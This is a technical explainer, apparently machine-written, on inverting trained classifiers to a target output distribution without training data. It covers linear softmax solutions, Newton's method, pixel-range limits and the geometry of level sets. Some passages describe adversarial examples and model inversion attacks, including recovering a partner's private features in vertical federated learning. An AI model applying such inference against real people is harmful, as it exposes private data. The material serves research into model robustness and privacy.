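# Inverting trained classifiers to a chosen output distribution without training data

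## What does it mean to invert a classifier to a chosen output distribution?

A classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that takes an input such as a photograph or a patient's record and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Inverting a classifier means choosing the probabilities first and then looking for an input that produces them. The full problem has three conditions: the new input must produce the chosen probabilities, it must stay similar to an existing input, and it must be found using the trained classifier but none of its training data. Researchers have worked on this since the 1980s, usually with one or two of the conditions at a time and under a confusing number of names.

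### From logits to an output distribution

A typical classifier first gives each class a score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox, and gives one photograph the logits (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). These probabilities are the output distribution for that photograph, also called a probability mass function (PMF).

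Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the common factor cancels. For example, the logits (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0). An output distribution therefore fixes the differences between logits but not their overall level. Exponentials are always positive, so every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2026) note when they set up the softmax model in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*.

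Undoing the softmax step is easy. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) take the logarithm of each target probability and subtract the average of the logarithms. For the target (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), this gives logits of about (1.93, −0.96, −0.96), plus any constant added to all three. Finding an input that yields those logits is the hard part. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a three-class target constrains them with only two equations. If any input meets the target, many others probably do too, which is one reason to require that the answer stay near a given input.

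### The problem as an optimisation

Write $f(x)$ for the output distribution at input $x$, $x_0$ for the reference input and $q$ for the target distribution. The problem is then

$$\min_x \; d(x, x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = q,$$

where $d$ measures dissimilarity, for instance the Euclidean distance between pixel values. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, start from this form and add a further requirement, that the new image should look like realistic data.

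An exact equality is awkward to enforce on a deep network, so most methods replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_x \; d(x, x_0) + \lambda\, D\big(q \,\|\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much similarity to give up for a closer match. With a squared distance and a finite $\lambda$, the solution always stops a little short of the target, unless the reference input already matches. At a perfect match the divergence is flat, so nothing there offsets the gain from moving back towards $x_0$. In practice one tries several weights. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest a bisection search over the weight to recover the constrained version of their own problem, which has a target label in place of a full distribution. (Linear softmax classifiers allow an exact solution for a full distribution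 as well; deep networks generally need an iterative search.)

The usual choice for $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Many papers minimise the cross-entropy instead, $H(q,p) = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = H(q,p) - H(q)$, where $H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$ is the entropy of the target. Since $q$ is fixed during the search, $H(q)$ is constant, so both objectives have the same gradients and the same solutions. For the photograph above and the target (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the cross-entropy is 0.5576 and the entropy of the target is 0.3944, so the divergence is 0.1632. The choice matters only when judging how close the search is to a perfect match, where the divergence is zero and the cross-entropy is 0.3944.

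This equivalence depends on the order of the arguments. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, write the divergence with the model's output first, $\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\|q)$. The entropy term is then the entropy of $f(x)$, which changes with the input, so minimising cross-entropy would no longer give the same answer. A zero in the target would also make this version infinite for every input. Zhang and Wu avoid zeros by building their targets from finite logits.

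### Why a distribution demands more than a label

A label identifies only the class with the largest probability. The distributions (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) over cat, dog and fox both give the label "cat", and a search for any input labelled "cat" can stop as soon as the cat logit exceeds the other two. To produce (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the dog and fox logits must be equal, and the cat logit must exceed them by ln 18, about 2.89.

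The target (0.5, 0.5, 0) describes an input on the border between cat and dog, with zero probability for fox, so it corresponds to no single label. Such targets have practical uses. *BOSS* (Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia, 2021), a paper on bidirectional one-shot synthesis, uses as its motivating case a picture that still looks like a stop sign while a traffic-sign classifier splits its probability equally between "yield" and a speed limit.

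No input can produce exactly (0.5, 0.5, 0), though, because a softmax probability of zero would need an infinite gap between logits. With cat and dog tied, a fox logit 6.2 below them gives fox a probability of about 0.001, and each further tenfold reduction requires lowering the logit by about another 2.3. The constrained problem therefore has no solution for this target. In the penalised version, raising $\lambda$ keeps pushing the fox logit lower, which sacrifices more and more similarity for almost no change in the probabilities. The logarithm formula of Pattichis and colleagues also fails, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. One fix is to replace the zero with a small number, as in (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001). The other is to accept any output within a stated tolerance.

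Alkhouri and colleagues build tolerances into the definition. They ask for an input $x$ with $d(x, x_0) \leq \delta_s$ and $D(f(x), q) \leq \delta_c$. Any input within both bounds counts as a solution, even if it is not the nearest. In one experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they set a target of 0.6 for the true digit and divided the rest equally among the other nine. They allowed a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.2, on a scale where identical distributions score 0 and the maximum is 1. On the inputs they produced, the classifier gave the true digit 0.667 on average, and its outputs were an average distance of 0.19 from the target, just inside the bound. That is close enough for making a classifier less confident, but probably too rough for studying what the model does at exactly 0.6.

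### How much "data-free" leaves out

Researchers use the term "data-free" for quite different amounts of access.

The strictest methods use only the trained parameters, with no reference input. Pattichis and colleagues work this way, either starting their search from random values or working backwards through the layers from the target. The method in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) also has no reference input. It starts from random noise and lowers the cross-entropy until the output approaches a randomly drawn target distribution. Alkhouri and colleagues add a single reference input, which need not resemble the training data, and fit an untrained image-generating network to each problem. One use they propose is creating an image that looks like a shirt but that a digit classifier classifies as a 5 with high confidence.

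Other methods also use statistics stored in the network's layers. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network and keeps running averages of them from training, which are saved in the model file. DeepInversion, which Thiagarajan and colleagues build on, uses these averages to keep synthetic images close to the training distribution. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, have no such layers. For these models, *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) computes the statistics from real data and stores them. It still describes the setting as data-free, on the grounds that the statistics are highly compressed and identify nobody. Someone who has only the published weights can't compute these statistics, though the reasoning may be fair as a point about privacy.

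Thiagarajan and colleagues use a more demanding method, which trains a second network alongside the classifier to predict the classifier's error on each input. During inversion, they use these predictions to steer away from images on which the classifier would probably fail. The inversion step uses no training data, but adding the predictor to an ordinary downloaded classifier requires labelled examples. The method therefore meets the data-free condition only for models already trained with such a predictor.

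The loosest use of the term allows data from other sources. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that search the outputs of a generative model, trained for example on public images, instead of searching over raw pixels. This makes the results more realistic, but Zhou and colleagues note that the benefit depends on how well the model's training images match the private ones. It also makes it harder to draw conclusions about the classifier, because much of the detail in a convincing face may come from the public photographs. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) instead uses outside data to train a second network that maps a list of class probabilities back to an input.

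### Neighbouring problems

Several better-known problems use the same methods. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to see a meaningful difference, but enough to change the model's output. Most attacks aim only for a wrong label. A counterfactual explanation is a small change that is meaningful to a person, such as the rise in income that would get a refused loan approved. Activation maximisation searches for an input that maximises the score of one neuron or class, normally without a reference input or target value. Training-data reconstruction tries to recover the model's training examples, or private facts about them, so its success depends on how closely the results resemble real records.

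Reconstructing training data and inverting to a target distribution are easy to confuse because both are often called "model inversion". An input can produce exactly the target distribution and look nothing like the training data. The reconstruction method in *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers* (2025) therefore needs extra terms in its objective. These terms favour inputs that the model classifies confidently, that keep their classification under small disturbances, and that produce small gradients with respect to the model's weights. The paper treats all three properties as typical of training examples.

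The phrase "class probability distribution" can also mislead, because it can mean how often a model predicts each class over many inputs. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) use it this way in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*. For each input, their method picks a target class at random, with odds chosen to produce the desired overall frequencies, and then applies an ordinary targeted attack. They tested it on spoken commands, where a target of (0.5, 0.5, 0) could mean a thousand recordings of which the model labels half "yes" and half "no", each with near certainty. Inversion to the same target would look for one recording for which the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to both "yes" and "no".

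### Where the problem comes from

Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that backpropagation, which computes how a network's error depends on its weights, can compute how the error depends on the input just as well. He trained a small network to pronounce seven words, including "can", "car" and "won", and then froze the weights. Starting from neutral values for the letters, he adjusted those values by gradient descent until the network's output matched a given sound, in effect recovering a spelling from a pronunciation. His targets were patterns of output activity, scored by squared error, that did not have to form a probability distribution. He noted that the problem has fewer equations than unknowns and proposed looking for solutions "nearest, in some sense, to a given starting point", which is essentially the reference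 condition.

Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the same least-squares approach and reported that the input it finds depends on where the search begins. They recommended inversion for examining networks and testing their reliability. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, gave a formula for an inverse with no component in the directions that leave the network's output unchanged.

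"Inverse classification" is the name of a more practical line of work. Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers*, use it for finding the changes to an input that most raise the probability of a desired label within a total budget for those changes. They cite earlier work under the same name. In their example, changing features a patient can control, such as diet, while keeping her age fixed lowers her predicted risk of cardiovascular disease from 32% to 3%. The method keeps a reference input, but it raises one probability as far as the budget allows instead of aiming for a set distribution. It also uses training data to estimate how features such as blood glucose respond to changes in the others.

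Zhang and Wu came close to the full problem in 2019. They keep the network fixed, design a target distribution over all the classes, and minimise the output's divergence from it plus a penalty on the size of the change to a given image. But they use the distribution to put chosen labels in a chosen order, and an attack succeeds if the order is right, whatever the exact probabilities. For five chosen labels out of a thousand, without the optional adjustment for similar labels, the target probabilities are about 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10.

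Alkhouri and colleagues seem to have been the first to explicitly pose all three conditions together. In the first version of their paper, from August 2021, they seek an example that produces a "predefined Probability Mass Function" while staying similar to a desired example, "without access to any training dataset".

Alkhouri and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof takes a known hard puzzle, finding $k$ points in a network that are all linked to each other, and turns it into a classifier with one input per point. One of the classifier's two logits grows with the number of points switched on, and the other with the number of links between them. The reference input has every point off, and the similarity bound allows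 at most $k$ points to be switched on. The target is the distribution that $k$ fully linked points would produce, so a matching input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The written proof has a small gap, since it treats the target as fixing both logits when softmax fixes only their difference. The result still holds, because for $k$ above 3, no other choice within the similarity bound makes the difference large enough. But it concerns the worst case, for a network built to encode a puzzle. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same researchers' search reached the wanted label every time, in about 17 to 22 seconds per image on average.

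## How is the nearest matching input found for a linear softmax classifier?

A linear softmax classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, then applies softmax. For this model, a formula gives the exact nearest matching input using only the weights and the reference input. The last layer of most deep classifiers has the same form but takes features from the earlier layers as its input, so the linear case matters for them too.

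### Turning probabilities into linear equations

Suppose the input $x$ has $D$ features and there are $K$ classes. The logits are $z = Ax + b$, where $A$ is a $K$ by $D$ matrix of weights with one row $a_i$ for each class, and $b$ is a list of $K$ constants, the biases. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels their shared denominator, so the logarithm of the ratio is just a difference of logits:

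$$\ln \frac{p_i}{p_K} = z_i - z_K = (a_i - a_K)^\top x + b_i - b_K$$

This is the log-odds of class $i$ against class $K$. Setting it to the value that the target requires gives one linear equation for every class except the last:

$$(a_i - a_K)^\top x = \ln \frac{q_i}{q_K} - (b_i - b_K), \qquad i = 1, \dots, K-1$$

An input that satisfies all $K-1$ equations produces the target ratios between probabilities, and since probabilities sum to one, it also produces the target probabilities. In matrix form the equations are $Mx = c$, where $M$ stacks the differences between weight rows and $c$ stacks the right-hand sides.

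Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, used equations of this kind to demonstrate a privacy risk. In their example, a bank and a financial technology company run a classifier together. The bank knows two of an applicant's features, the company knows the other two, and the bank sees the final probabilities. Three classes give two equations, which are enough to solve for the company's two features. From probabilities rounded to three decimals, the bank would infer a deposit of about 8,012 and a shopping frequency of 3.05, when the true values are 8,000 and 3. The algebra is the same here even though the bank observes the output distribution instead of choosing it and has no reference input.

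Luo and colleagues state that the answer is unique whenever the number of unknown features is at most $K-1$. The columns of $M$ must also be linearly independent, because the equations can't separate two features whose weights have the same ratio in every row. Luo and colleagues subtract neighbouring classes instead of comparing each class with the last one. This makes no difference to an exact match, because any invertible recombination of the equations has the same solutions, as Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022) point out in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*.

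### When a match exists

Given suitable logits, softmax can produce any distribution whose entries are all positive (Gao and Pavel, 2017, *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*). If no input to the classifier produces such a distribution, it is because the linear layer cannot produce the required differences between logits.

If the rows of $M$ are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, then $Mx = c$ has a solution for every $c$, so every positive target is attainable. This requires at least $K-1$ features. A ten-class classifier of images with hundreds of pixels will usually meet the condition.

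If the rows are dependent, some targets are unreachable. For example, the odds between two classes with identical weights are the same for every input. In a three-class model with weight rows (2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) and no biases, the second logit is always halfway between the other two, so the second probability is the geometric mean of the others. No input can produce the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.2 is about 0.316.

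Models with far more classes than features always have this problem. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) studies models that predict missing facts in large databases of linked entities. It describes the attainable log-ratios as a linear subspace, so the model can't represent a distribution whose log-ratios fall outside it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which choose among many more tokens than their output layer has input dimensions. It adds that the limit doesn't restrict which token can be most probable, so a target label can be attainable even when a full target distribution isn't.

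### The nearest match

If $x$ and $x'$ both match the target, then $M(x - x') = 0$, so their difference lies in the null space of $M$. Conversely, adding any vector from the null space to one match gives another. The matching inputs therefore form a flat set: a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. With independent rows it has $D - K + 1$ dimensions, which for ten classes and 28 by 28 pixels comes to 775. (In deep networks, level sets are generally curved.)

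The shortest step from the reference input $x_0$ to a flat set is perpendicular to the set. The vectors perpendicular to the null space are exactly the weighted sums of the rows of $M$, so the answer has the form $x = x_0 + M^\top \mu$ for some list $\mu$ of $K-1$ numbers. Substituting this into $Mx = c$ gives $MM^\top \mu = c - Mx_0$, and therefore

$$x^* = x_0 + M^\top (MM^\top)^{-1}(c - Mx_0) = x_0 + M^+(c - Mx_0).$$

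Here $M^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix, even when $M$ has dependent rows and $MM^\top$ has no inverse. Any other match differs from $x^*$ by a nonzero null-space vector $v$, and by Pythagoras its squared distance from the reference is larger by $\|v\|^2$, so the nearest match is unique. Rassouli and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for one reference, the midpoint of features scaled between 0 and 1, and the same proof works for any other reference.

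As an example, take a three-class model with weight rows (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0), no biases, and the reference input (1, 0, 3). The logits at the reference are (2, 0, 0), which give an output distribution of about (0.787, 0.107, 0.107). For the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the two equations are

$$2x_1 = \ln \frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.916, \qquad 2x_2 = \ln \frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.405.$$

The two equations fix $x_1$ at about 0.458 and $x_2$ at about 0.203. Neither contains $x_3$, so the nearest match keeps the reference's value of 3. That match is (0.458, 0.203, 3), at a distance of $\sqrt{0.542^2 + 0.203^2} \approx 0.579$ from the reference. The input (0.458, 0.203, 300) has exactly the same output distribution. A search for the nearest input with the target's label would have returned the reference unchanged, since class 1 already has the highest probability there.

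For a linear layer, Pattichis and colleagues instead choose the logits that average zero, apply the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix $A$ itself, and add random null-space vectors to generate varied inputs. Fixing the average adds an equation that the target doesn't require, and in the worked example this causes the method to miss the target. The logits for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) that average zero are about (0.476, −0.035, −0.441), but this model's third logit is always 0. The pseudoinverse returns the closest-fitting input, (0.238, −0.018, 0), where the model's output is (0.450, 0.270, 0.280). Using log-odds avoids this error.

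Even an attainable target can require a very large change in the input. With two classes, the distance to the nearest match is the required change in log-odds divided by the length of $a_1 - a_2$. If these two weight rows are nearly the same, even a modest shift in probability requires a large change in the input. For numerical stability, Pattichis and colleagues adjust the cutoff below which the pseudoinverse ignores a weak direction. The output can then miss the target if reaching it depends on an ignored direction.

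The nearest input also depends on the distance measure. Changing a feature's units from metres to centimetres makes the same physical change count a hundred times as much. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, discuss a popular remedy: add up the absolute changes, weighting each by dividing it by that feature's typical spread in the training data. These weights require training data, but they note that all the weights can be set to 1 instead. With either choice, finding the nearest match becomes a linear programme, which standard solvers handle quickly. At least one optimal solution changes at most $K-1$ features, whereas the Euclidean solution usually makes small changes to nearly all features.

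### The penalised problem for a single class

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada study the penalised problem for a target class $k$:

$$\min_x \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 - \ln p_k(x)$$

In this formula $\lambda$ multiplies the distance, whereas in the earlier penalised formula it multiplied the divergence, so raising $\lambda$ now keeps the input nearer the reference and loosens the match. The method keeps the reference input and needs no training data, but it drops the target distribution.

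The function $-\ln p_k$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It isn't strongly convex, because it is constant along the null space of $M$. Adding the squared distance gives the objective a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, which makes it strongly convex and so guarantees exactly one minimiser. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada warn that using $-p_k$ instead of $-\ln p_k$ creates local minima, apparently including a useless one very near the reference.

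They find the minimiser with Newton's method. At each step, the method fits a quadratic function to the objective using the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), then moves towards the minimum of that quadratic. A line search shortens the step if the full one would not lower the objective. They prove that, for this problem, the method converges from any starting point. Close to the solution, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

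Newton's method is normally impractical with many features, because each step requires solving a $D$ by $D$ linear system. Here the Hessian has a special form:

$$H = \lambda I + A^\top S A, \qquad S = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The second term involves at most $K-1$ independent directions, and in all the others the curvature is exactly $\lambda$. A standard matrix identity then reduces the work to a $K$ by $K$ system. One way to write it is

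$$H^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - A^\top(\lambda I + SAA^\top)^{-1}SA\right),$$

where the matrix in the inner inverse is only $K$ by $K$. The program can compute $AA^\top$ once and reuse it at every step. For their largest problem, with 131,072 features and 16 classes, the full Hessian would have about 17 billion entries and take up roughly 137 gigabytes in double precision. The reduced system is 16 by 16.

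With two classes, the minimiser lies on the line through the reference in the direction $a_1 - a_2$, so the only unknown is its position on that line. Finding it requires solving one equation in one variable, which in the experiments was about 100 times faster than running Newton's method on all the features.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested the multi-class method in Matlab on an eight-core PC with 16 gigabytes of memory. They used MNIST digits, news stories represented by word statistics, and two sets of image features from VGG16, an image-recognition network. For each dataset they set up 50 problems, 40 of them aimed at the class the model considered least likely for the reference. Newton's method took around 10 iterations and 1 to 100 milliseconds per problem. The next-best methods, conjugate gradients and L-BFGS, took about ten times as long. On one news-story problem, Newton's method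 reached machine precision in 17 iterations, while L-BFGS needed about 145 and gradient descent more than 1,000.

They also solved each problem for 100 values of $\lambda$, which gives a user a range of answers from cautious to confident. Starting each search from the previous solution made the whole series four to five times faster than always starting from the reference:

| Data | Features ($D$) | Classes ($K$) | Starting from previous solution | Starting from reference |
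|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 10 | 0.021 s | 0.093 s |
| VGG16 features, 64 × 64 images | 8,192 | 16 | 0.079 s | 0.296 s |
| News stories | 47,236 | 51 | 1.35 s | 6.75 s |
| VGG16 features, 256 × 256 images | 131,072 | 16 | 1.46 s | 6.15 s |

These results are convincing evidence that the optimisation is fast, but the two VGG16 rows need some care because the method returns a list of network features for them, and there may be no image that produces it.

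### Extending the method to any target distribution

The paper covers only single-class targets. What follows is a derivation that extends its method to any target $q$ with positive entries. Replace $-\ln p_k$ with the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$. Since $\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the entries of $q$ sum to one, the objective becomes

$$E_q(x) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - q^\top z, \qquad z = Ax + b.$$

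The target appears only in the last term, which is linear in $x$. The gradient of $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to the logits is the softmax function, a fact that Gao and Pavel also use. The derivatives are therefore

$$\nabla E_q = \lambda(x - x_0) + A^\top(p - q), \qquad \nabla^2 E_q = \lambda I + A^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)A.$$

The Hessian does not depend on $q$, because $q$ appears only in a linear term, whose second derivative is zero. At any given input, the Hessian is therefore the same matrix as in the single-class problem. Strong convexity, the unique minimiser, the $K$ by $K$ Newton step and the convergence proof all carry over.

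When $\lambda$ is small, gradient descent is much slower for a target such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) than for a single class. In the single-class problem, a small $\lambda$ pushes the solution towards a probability of 1 for class $k$, so the matrix $S$ almost vanishes and the curvature near the solution is about $\lambda$ in every direction. With the mixed target, $S$ doesn't vanish, and some directions are much more curved than others. Newton's method corrects for this uneven curvature, so its run times should stay similar, although the published experiments didn't include such targets.

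At the minimiser the gradient is zero, so $\lambda(x - x_0) = A^\top(q - p)$. An exact match would make the right-hand side zero and force $x = x_0$, which is why the penalised answer stops short of the target for any $\lambda$ above zero. The same equation shows that the answer never moves along the free directions, since the entries of $q - p$ sum to zero and $A^\top(q-p)$ is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of $M$. In the worked example, the third coordinate stays at 3 for every $\lambda$, and the other two give these results:

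| $\lambda$ | Output distribution | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | (0.638, 0.213, 0.150) | 0.326 |
| 0.1 | (0.524, 0.289, 0.187) | 0.531 |
| 0.01 | (0.503, 0.299, 0.198) | 0.573 |
| exact match | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.579 |

The convergence in the table holds for every attainable target. Let $x_\lambda$ be the penalised answer and $x^*$ the exact nearest match. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence in place of the cross-entropy, the mismatch term is zero at $x^*$. Since $x_\lambda$ does at least as well as $x^*$ on the objective,

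$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x_\lambda - x_0\|^2 + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, f(x_\lambda)) \le \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x^* - x_0\|^2.$$

Neither term on the left can be negative, so $x_\lambda$ is never farther from the reference than $x^*$, and its divergence from the target is at most $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x^* - x_0\|^2$. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, so does the divergence. Any limit of $x_\lambda$ therefore matches the target and is no farther from the reference than $x^*$, so it must be $x^*$, the only input that satisfies both conditions.

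A more general result covers unattainable targets. *A proximal-gradient inertial algorithm with Tikhonov regularization* (2024) uses the fact that the minimisers of a convex function plus a shrinking quadratic penalty tend to the function's own minimiser closest to the origin. With the reference as the origin, the penalised answer tends to the nearest of the inputs whose outputs come closest to the target in divergence. For the earlier model whose second logit is always halfway between the others, the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) leads to an output of about (0.495, 0.310, 0.195). The pseudoinverse also gives an answer here, but it fits the log-odds by least squares, so its answer depends on which class the equations use for comparison.

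If the target is attainable and the input has no limits, the exact formula is simpler and faster because it requires solving only one small linear system. The penalised version is more useful when the target is unattainable, or for seeing how much similarity is lost with each improvement in the match.

### Pixel ranges and other limits

So far the features could take any value, but pixel values usually have to lie between 0 and 1. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada leave input constraints to future work, so their method can produce digit images with pixels outside that range.

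With such limits, the allowed matches are the part of the flat set that lies inside a box. Rassouli and colleagues describe this region as a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and note that the pseudoinverse solution can fall outside it. The region can be empty even if an input would match the target without the limits. Suppose the first two features in the worked example must lie between 0 and 1. The highest possible probability for class 1 is then 0.787, reached at the reference. The target (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) would need a first feature of about 1.445, so no allowed input matches it.

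Clipping, which moves each out-of-range value to the nearest limit, generally changes the output so that it no longer matches the target. For example, if the log-odds between two classes are $x_1 + x_2$, the reference (0.9, 0.2) gives the first class a probability of 0.750. Raising this to 0.846 requires log-odds of 1.7, and the nearest unrestricted match is (1.2, 0.5). Clipping the first feature to its limit of 1 gives (1, 0.5), with a probability of only 0.818. The nearest match within the limits is (1, 0.7), because the second feature must increase further to bring the log-odds to 1.7.

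For two classes, this answer is simple to find. *FairRARI* (2026), a paper on ranking the nodes of a network fairly, reproduces a textbook theorem for finding the nearest point in a box that satisfies one linear equation. The method shifts the reference along the equation's weights, clips the result to the box, and adjusts the size of the shift until the clipped point satisfies the equation. In the example, a shift of 0.5 gives (1.4, 0.7), which clips to (1, 0.7).

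With more classes, the problem is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software can solve. It has exactly one solution whenever some allowed input matches. One of Rassouli and colleagues' estimates of the hidden features is the solution of such a programme, with the midpoint of the box as the reference. A tolerance stated in log-odds is easy to add because it turns each equation into a pair of linear inequalities. Artelt and Hammer use such pairs for models that predict a single number.

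A simpler method alternates between projecting onto the flat set and clipping to the box. *On the Effectiveness of Projection Methods for Convex Feasibility Problems* (2009) describes it for linear equations within a box. The method converges to an allowed match if one exists, but not necessarily the nearest. Dykstra's algorithm, a variant that carries a correction from each round to the next, converges to the nearest allowed match.

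Features that take only certain values, such as a patient's number of children, are harder to handle. For linear classifiers, Artelt and Hammer point to mixed-integer programming, which is NP-hard in general, although solvers often find good approximate answers quickly. There may also be no exact match, because a finite number of inputs can produce only a finite number of output distributions. Similarly, saving a matching image moves its output slightly off the target, because ordinary image files typically round each colour value to one of 256 levels.

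## How many inputs of a deep network share one output distribution?

For a linear classifier, the matching inputs form a single flat set with $D-K+1$ dimensions. For a deep network, the set is curved and split into pieces, but it has the same dimension near most matching inputs. This dimension is 775 for a ten-class classifier of 28 by 28 digit images, and 149,529 for a 1,000-class classifier of 224 by 224 colour photographs.

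The number of possible saved images is finite, so we can count them. There are $256^{784}$ greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about $10^{1888}$. A program that stores ten probabilities as 32-bit numbers can return at most $2^{320}$ different lists, about $10^{96}$. So on average, more than $10^{1791}$ images share each list that the program actually returns, but a particular target may have no matching image.

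### Where the dimension comes from

Let $g(x)$ be the list of $K-1$ log-odds at input $x$, with $g_i(x) = z_i(x) - z_K(x)$. A matching input solves $g(x) = c$, where $c_i = \ln(q_i/q_K)$. Let $J(x)$ be the $(K-1) \times D$ Jacobian of $g$. A small step $v$ changes the log-odds by about $J(x)v$, so a small step in the null space of $J(x)$ leaves the output almost unchanged.

If the rows of $J(x)$ are linearly independent, $x$ is a regular point and the null space has $D-K+1$ dimensions. By the implicit function theorem, the output then stays exactly the same along a surface of that dimension through $x$. The surface is generally curved in a deep network because $J$ varies with $x$, unlike in a linear model, where $J$ is constant.

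*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) proves the single-output case, in which a regular level set has $D-1$ dimensions. Fixing the probability of one class removes one dimension, and fixing a full distribution over 1,000 classes removes 999. Matching all 1,000 logits removes 1,000, because it also fixes their overall level, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

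### Flat pieces, and where the count fails

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network computes only weighted sums and adds constants, so the log-odds are linear in the input. The matching inputs then solve the same kind of equations as in a linear classifier, but these solutions are valid only in the region of input space where that pattern holds. The level set of a ReLU network therefore consists of flat pieces, one for each region it crosses, joined at the edges.

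A network with two inputs and two classes shows this. Suppose its log-odds are $\max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0)$. The target (0.731, 0.269) requires log-odds of 1, and the matching inputs form three straight pieces:

- the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where both units are on;
- the ray running down from (1, 0), where only the first is on;
- the ray running left from (0, 1), where only the second is on.

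Each piece has one dimension, as the count predicts. The count fails for the target (0.5, 0.5), which requires log-odds of zero. The log-odds are zero whenever neither input coordinate is positive, so the level set is a quarter of the plane. The target (0.4, 0.6) requires negative log-odds, which no input produces.

The set of matching inputs can also be smaller than the count predicts. If the log-odds are $1 - \|x\|^2$, they peak at the origin, so only the origin matches the target at that peak, instead of a whole surface of inputs.

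These failures affect few targets if the network can vary all its log-odds independently. In a ReLU network, a region where the rows of $J$ are dependent can produce only a lower-dimensional set of log-odds. There are finitely many regions, so the affected targets have zero total volume. Sard's theorem gives the same conclusion for smooth networks. But if a 1,000-class model has a bottleneck, such as a hidden layer of 20 units, at most 20 of the 999 conditions can be independent, so almost every target is unattainable. The attainable targets usually have level sets of $D-20$ dimensions or more.

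Allowing a tolerance enlarges the set of acceptable inputs. The set then has all $D$ dimensions, because any small enough step from an exact match still counts, though it may be extremely thin in some directions. Along a direction in which the log-odds change by $\sigma$ per unit of distance, a tolerance of $\epsilon$ allows a step of about $\epsilon/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is tiny, the input can move far along that direction and stay within tolerance, even though the direction isn't in the null space.

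Because the pieces are flat, one could find the nearest match exactly by solving a small convex problem in every region and keeping the closest answer. The number of regions makes this infeasible for all but tiny networks, since a network with 900 ReLU units has up to $2^{900}$ on-off patterns.

### Do these sets contain meaningfully different inputs?

In principle, the 775-dimensional set of inputs could contain only versions of the same handwritten 3 with different slants and stroke widths, so its high dimension alone is little evidence that it contains anything else. Three experiments from 2018 and 2023 tested what else such sets contain.

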